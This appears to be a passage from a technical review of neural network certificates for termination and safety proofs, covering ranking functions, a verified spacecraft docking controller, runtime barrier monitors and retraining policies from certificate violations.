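$$f(x,y,z) = \max(y-x,0) + \max(z-x,0)$$

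has the values 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. A network with two neurons can represent it exactly, and its training loss on these ten steps is zero.

But other functions also have zero loss on the same ten steps. One of them is

$$g(x,y,z) = \max(y+z+5-x,\,0),$$

which has the values 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 on one execution and 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 on the other. Nothing in the data distinguishes it from a real ranking function. Yet if the program starts with 0, 10 and −20, $g$ is 0 before and after the first step, although the loop still has nine steps to go.

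A solver can tell the two apart because it reads the program and covers all integers. It has to prove that

$$(x<y \ \text{ or } \ x<z) \;\Rightarrow\; f(x,y,z) - f(x+1,y,z) \ge 1.$$

This is easy to confirm by hand. If $x < y$, the first term of $f$ falls by 1 and the second cannot rise. If $x < z$, the second term falls by 1 and the first cannot rise. For $g$, the same check fails, and the solver can return the start 0, 10, −20 as a counterexample.

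Giacobbe and colleagues used networks of seven neurons and 1,000 recorded executions per program to prove that 76.6% of 110 standard benchmark programs stop. Two established tools, AProVE and Ultimate, proved this for 89.1% and 86.4%. On 14 other programs, whose conditions were nonlinear or contained "or", the networks succeeded on 92.9% and the best competitor on 50%, but the researchers wrote these programs themselves to bring out differences between the tools.

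Their method trains a network and then checks it. If the check fails, the method returns "inconclusive" and does not use the counterexample for further training. Some checks fail because the network fits every recorded execution but not the program itself. This can happen when a loop usually stops after a step or two, leaving few steps to learn from.

A failed check can also be misleading, because the counterexample may be a state that the program never reaches. Consider a loop that starts with $j = i$ and, while $i < 100$, adds 1 to $i$ and then copies $i$ into $j$. The function $100 - j$ falls at every step of every real execution. But if the solver isn't given the fact that $i$ and $j$ are always equal, it will also consider states where they differ, and the function can rise there.

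The car certificate of Subramanian and colleagues has been checked only on the sampled runs, like $f$ and $g$ before the solver runs.

### A verified spacecraft controller

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) proves that a neural network policy completes a reach-avoid task. A spacecraft moving in a plane has to dock with another while staying below a speed limit of roughly 0.2 metres per second, which rises slightly with the distance between them. Like the car, the spacecraft has four state variables, here two for position and two for velocity.

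They first trained policies of several sizes with PPO and simulated 4,000 runs of each. Safety was harder to learn than docking. A network with two layers of 16 neurons always docked but was safe on only 30% of runs. A network with two layers of 64 docked and stayed safe on every run, and one with two layers of 200 was safe on 92%.

Their certificate gives unsafe states high values instead of negative ones. For some numbers $\alpha > \beta$ and a margin $\varepsilon > 0$, it must satisfy three conditions:

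- Its value is at most $\beta$ at every starting state.
- Wherever its value is at most $\beta$ outside the goal, it falls by at least $\varepsilon$ in one step.
- Its value is at least $\alpha$ at every unsafe state.

If the function also has a lower bound, these conditions guarantee that every run reaches the goal safely.

Mandal and colleagues made training easier with a method they call filtering. The certificate program first checks the state's region and returns a fixed value of −10 in the goal region or 1.2 in the unsafe region. The network handles only the remaining states, so it doesn't have to learn a sudden jump at the edge of a region. The car certificate could also use a filter. Because the tester knows where the obstacle is, the filter could return −1 at every unsafe state, and the condition on unsafe states would hold exactly, even far from any demonstration.

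Each round of the loop trained the policy and the certificate together until the loss was zero. Marabou, a neural network verifier, then searched for counterexamples, and the loop added several points around each one to keep the network from merely memorising a single state. The policy had two layers of 20 neurons and the certificate two layers of 30, the smallest sizes for which the loop finished in reasonable time.

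Without filtering, the loop produced only one proof in all the trials, for the smallest starting region. With filtering, all five trials succeeded for starts within 2 metres of the target along each axis, and two of five succeeded for starts within 3 metres. None finished within 12 hours for starts within 4 metres.

To cover starts further from the target, they built the proof in stages. The first policy and certificate cover the starts near the target. Each later policy starts further out and only has to reach the region covered by the previous certificate, where the previous policy takes over. In the corridor, this would mean proving that one policy succeeds from positions 0 to 5, and then that another gets from positions 6 to 10 into that range. Five stages covered starts up to 11 metres away, an area about 13 times as large as the 3-metre square. This took 5.7 hours, counting only the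 fastest of five trials at each stage.

The proof gives only a very loose limit on how long the spacecraft takes to dock. The verifier checked that the certificate's value fell by at least 0.0000001 per step, and at that rate the value would need 110 million steps to fall from 1 to −10. In simulation, most of the PPO policies docked in 50 to 60 steps on average. The fall required in training was 1,000 times larger than the one the verifier checked, which left room for small errors.

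*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024), a companion paper, tried two other approaches on the same problem. The first, k-induction, which works on stretches of $k$ steps at a time, could prove docking when the policy was trained with the later proof in mind. The second, reachability analysis, which tracks all the states the spacecraft could be in, produced no guarantee.

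### What a proof for the car would need

These proofs require a formula for the motion, networks the verifier can handle, and usually a bounded region to search. The spacecraft's motion follows linear equations, which suits Marabou. A car's motion depends on the sine and cosine of its orientation, so a verifier would have to approximate these functions or, like dReal, work with them directly. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019) objected that the method did not address unknown motion, such as that of a real robot, or motion with abrupt changes, such as walking.

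Size is also a problem. The car's LSTM has about 13,000 weights, compared with about 1,100 for the spacecraft certificate. The LSTM's memory holds another 128 numbers, and a verifier would have to consider every combination of them that could occur. The obvious first step would be to replace the LSTM with a small network without memory.

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, report how quickly verification time can grow with network size. They checked barrier functions for a satellite with six state variables. Checking a network with two layers of 8 neurons took 50 seconds and one with four layers of 8 took 253 seconds, but the check of a network with eight layers of 16 had not finished after two hours. Finding a fault can be much quicker than proving there is none. For an even deeper network, the verifier returned a counterexample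 in 6 seconds.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes scale as the main challenge in obtaining valid certificates. Language models may change this. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), they write certificates that a solver or the proof assistant Lean checks. A certificate written as a short formula could be far easier to check than a network with thousands of weights.

Each policy needs its own proof, because the decrease condition refers to the next state, which depends on the policy. Ten algorithms and twenty car tasks would require 200 proofs, unless one proof can cover several tasks. Even successful proofs would not give the tester a common standard for comparing policies. The tester could still compare them by the size of the region of starting states each proof covers, though a larger region may partly reflect luck in training the certificate.

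A proof for a whole family also has to cover every task number. For twenty tasks, a verifier can treat the number as one more input or check each task separately. An infinite family needs a single argument that works for all numbers. In the corridor, that argument is one line: $x - (x-1) = 1$ at every position $x$. The proof for the program loop also covers infinitely many starting values. Proofs over infinitely many cases are therefore possible when the motion, the policy and the certificate are simple enough to reason about in general.

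GenRL's policies are harder to verify. Each weight changes from task to task by a fixed rule, and the network's layers multiply these weights together, so the action is a complicated function of the task number. Checking tasks 0 to 19 one by one would prove nothing about task 20, which has new weights.

The structure of the tasks can greatly reduce how much has to be proved. If the start and the goal move together and there is no obstacle, one proof in relative coordinates covers the whole family, as long as the policy also uses only those coordinates. If the goal stays fixed and the starts move farther away, the staged method fits well, because the proof for each new task only has to show that the car reaches the region covered by the previous proof. An infinite family would still need a proof that this step works for every task number.

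Such a proof should also not require values to fall from one task to the next, since no certificate with a fixed margin can meet that requirement on an infinite family of tasks.

### Checking only what lies just ahead

Most of the states that a full proof covers will never occur in practice. Henzinger and colleagues therefore check the certificate while the system is running, and only at the states it could reach soon. This can require checking far fewer points. With 100 grid points along each axis, covering the full space of six variables takes $10^{12}$ points, while covering a path as long as one axis takes only about 100.

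Their monitor does the following at each step:

1. It reads the current state and computes a region containing every state the system could reach within a set time, given the limits on its controls.
2. If this region contains no unsafe state, the system carries on.
3. Otherwise, the monitor searches between the current state and an unsafe one for a point where the barrier function is zero.
4. It checks the barrier condition around that point, one piece of the network at a time. Within each piece the same neurons are active, so the function is linear and the check is quick.
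5. It moves on to neighbouring pieces that overlap the region. If any check fails, it raises a warning, and a backup controller can take over.

To guarantee that the conditions will hold for the next $h$ seconds, the monitor has to check further ahead than $h$. It reads the state at fixed intervals, and each check must finish within one interval. Two extra intervals cover the computing time and the wait until the next result.

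The test system was a satellite approaching another one while staying within a safe line of sight. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average to look up to 20 seconds ahead, well within the 100 milliseconds between control decisions. It also found violations in the network whose full check had not finished in two hours.

The number of warnings depended heavily on how far ahead the monitor looked. It flagged 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead, though both tests used the same network, already known to be invalid. A warning means the certificate fails somewhere the satellite might go, so the share of flagged runs is not a failure rate. Henzinger and colleagues also acknowledge that a warning near the edge of the safe region may come too late for the backup controller.

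The monitor does not need access to the policy, which is convenient for checking safety but less so for checking that the policy reaches the goal. From any corridor position, the permitted actions include moving away from the goal, so a monitor without access to the policy can show at most that some permitted action would make progress, not that the policy will choose it.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) takes a statistical approach to this idea. "Anytime-valid" conclusions remain correct no matter when the observer stops, which matters for a monitor that runs continuously.

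### Using violations to retrain

Yu and colleagues can run the system and observe it but do not assume its rule of motion is known, so they cannot prove anything about states they have not tried. Instead, they use violations as new training data.

Their certificate monitor, CertPM, flags a state if it is unsafe, if the barrier function is negative there, or if the barrier value is falling too quickly. It estimates the rate of fall from two successive observations. The predictive monitor, PredPM, estimates how soon each of these problems could occur and flags the state if the time is below a threshold. (The formal definition has the comparison the other way round, but higher thresholds produced more warnings in the experiments, which fits the version described here.)

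The repair procedure runs the policy from many random starts and collects the flagged states. It then retrains the policy and the barrier function together on these states, using a hinge loss for each barrier condition. It can instead retrain only the barrier function.

For the delivery drone, Yu and colleagues monitored 1,000 runs and then measured the results on 50 new ones. They compared their monitors with one that flags only unsafe states. The PredPM row shows the thresholds that produced the most warnings.

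| | Flagged states | Time spent safe | Time barrier value was non-negative | Time its rate of fall was acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | – | 93.99% | 87.03% | 45.38% |
| Plain monitor | 878 | 96.61% | – | – |
| CertPM | 548 | 99.13% | 100% | 90.66% |
| PredPM | 1,000 | 99.09% | 100% | 91.67% |

Retraining with CertPM removed about 86% of the unsafe time, compared with 44% for the plain monitor, while using fewer flagged states. This is good evidence that certificate violations can be useful even when nobody has proved the certificate correct. A likely reason is that they flag states where a different action can still prevent a collision. The difference between CertPM and PredPM is too small to mean much with only 50 runs.

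These results concern safety, but Yu and colleagues also trained a Lyapunov function for the drone's progress towards its destination. After repair, the function's decrease condition held 91.32% of the time, up from 83.13%. This repair took far more data, using 3,000 violations from 25,000 monitored runs. In another test with both kinds of certificate, the repaired policy was safer and reached its destination in fewer steps on average.

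The procedure does not guarantee an improvement, although Yu and colleagues never saw a policy get worse. They recommend it for policies that already work fairly well, such as those that are safe at least 90% of the time.

### Is the policy or the certificate at fault?

The decrease condition compares the certificate's value at one state with its value at the next state, which depends on the policy's action. A violation therefore shows that the policy and the certificate are inconsistent, but not which of them is wrong. Retraining both avoids having to find out, but someone who wants to judge a policy needs to know.

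The policy is clearly at fault if a run gets into a loop before reaching the goal. If a run reaches its goal safely, the violations are false alarms, and the fault is clearly in the certificate. The ship policy of Yu and colleagues was close to the second case because it was already safe nearly all the time. They retrained only the barrier function, which reduced the violations considerably.

A run that fails without repeating a state is harder to judge. One could again keep the policy fixed and retrain the certificate several times from different initial weights. If the violations keep returning at the same states, the policy is the more likely cause. If they disappear, the policy may still be wrong. For example, a car that drives straight away from its goal for 30 steps never repeats a state, so a network can learn values for those states that fall from 30 to 1 without any violations.

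For the same reason, a drop in violations after retraining is not evidence of a better policy, because retraining the certificate alone can remove violations without changing the policy's actions. The convincing result in the drone experiment is the time spent safe, which Yu and colleagues measured without the certificate.

Subramanian plans to use certificate violations in training too. In his 2026 outline, he proposes a loop in which violations would guide changes to GenRL's rule for turning each task's policy into the next. He does not say in the outline whether the violations would still come from sampled runs or from a verifier that searches all states.

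Correcting a rule is riskier than correcting one policy, because the same few coefficients determine the policies for all tasks. A change that removes a violation on task 12 also alters the policies for tasks 1 to 11. If the certificate is wrong about task 12, the correction could break policies that already worked. Comparing the number of goals reached on the earlier tasks before and after each correction would catch this.

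The loop would also turn test tasks into training tasks. Once violations on tasks 5 to 9 have influenced the rule, only later tasks can test how well the policies generalise.
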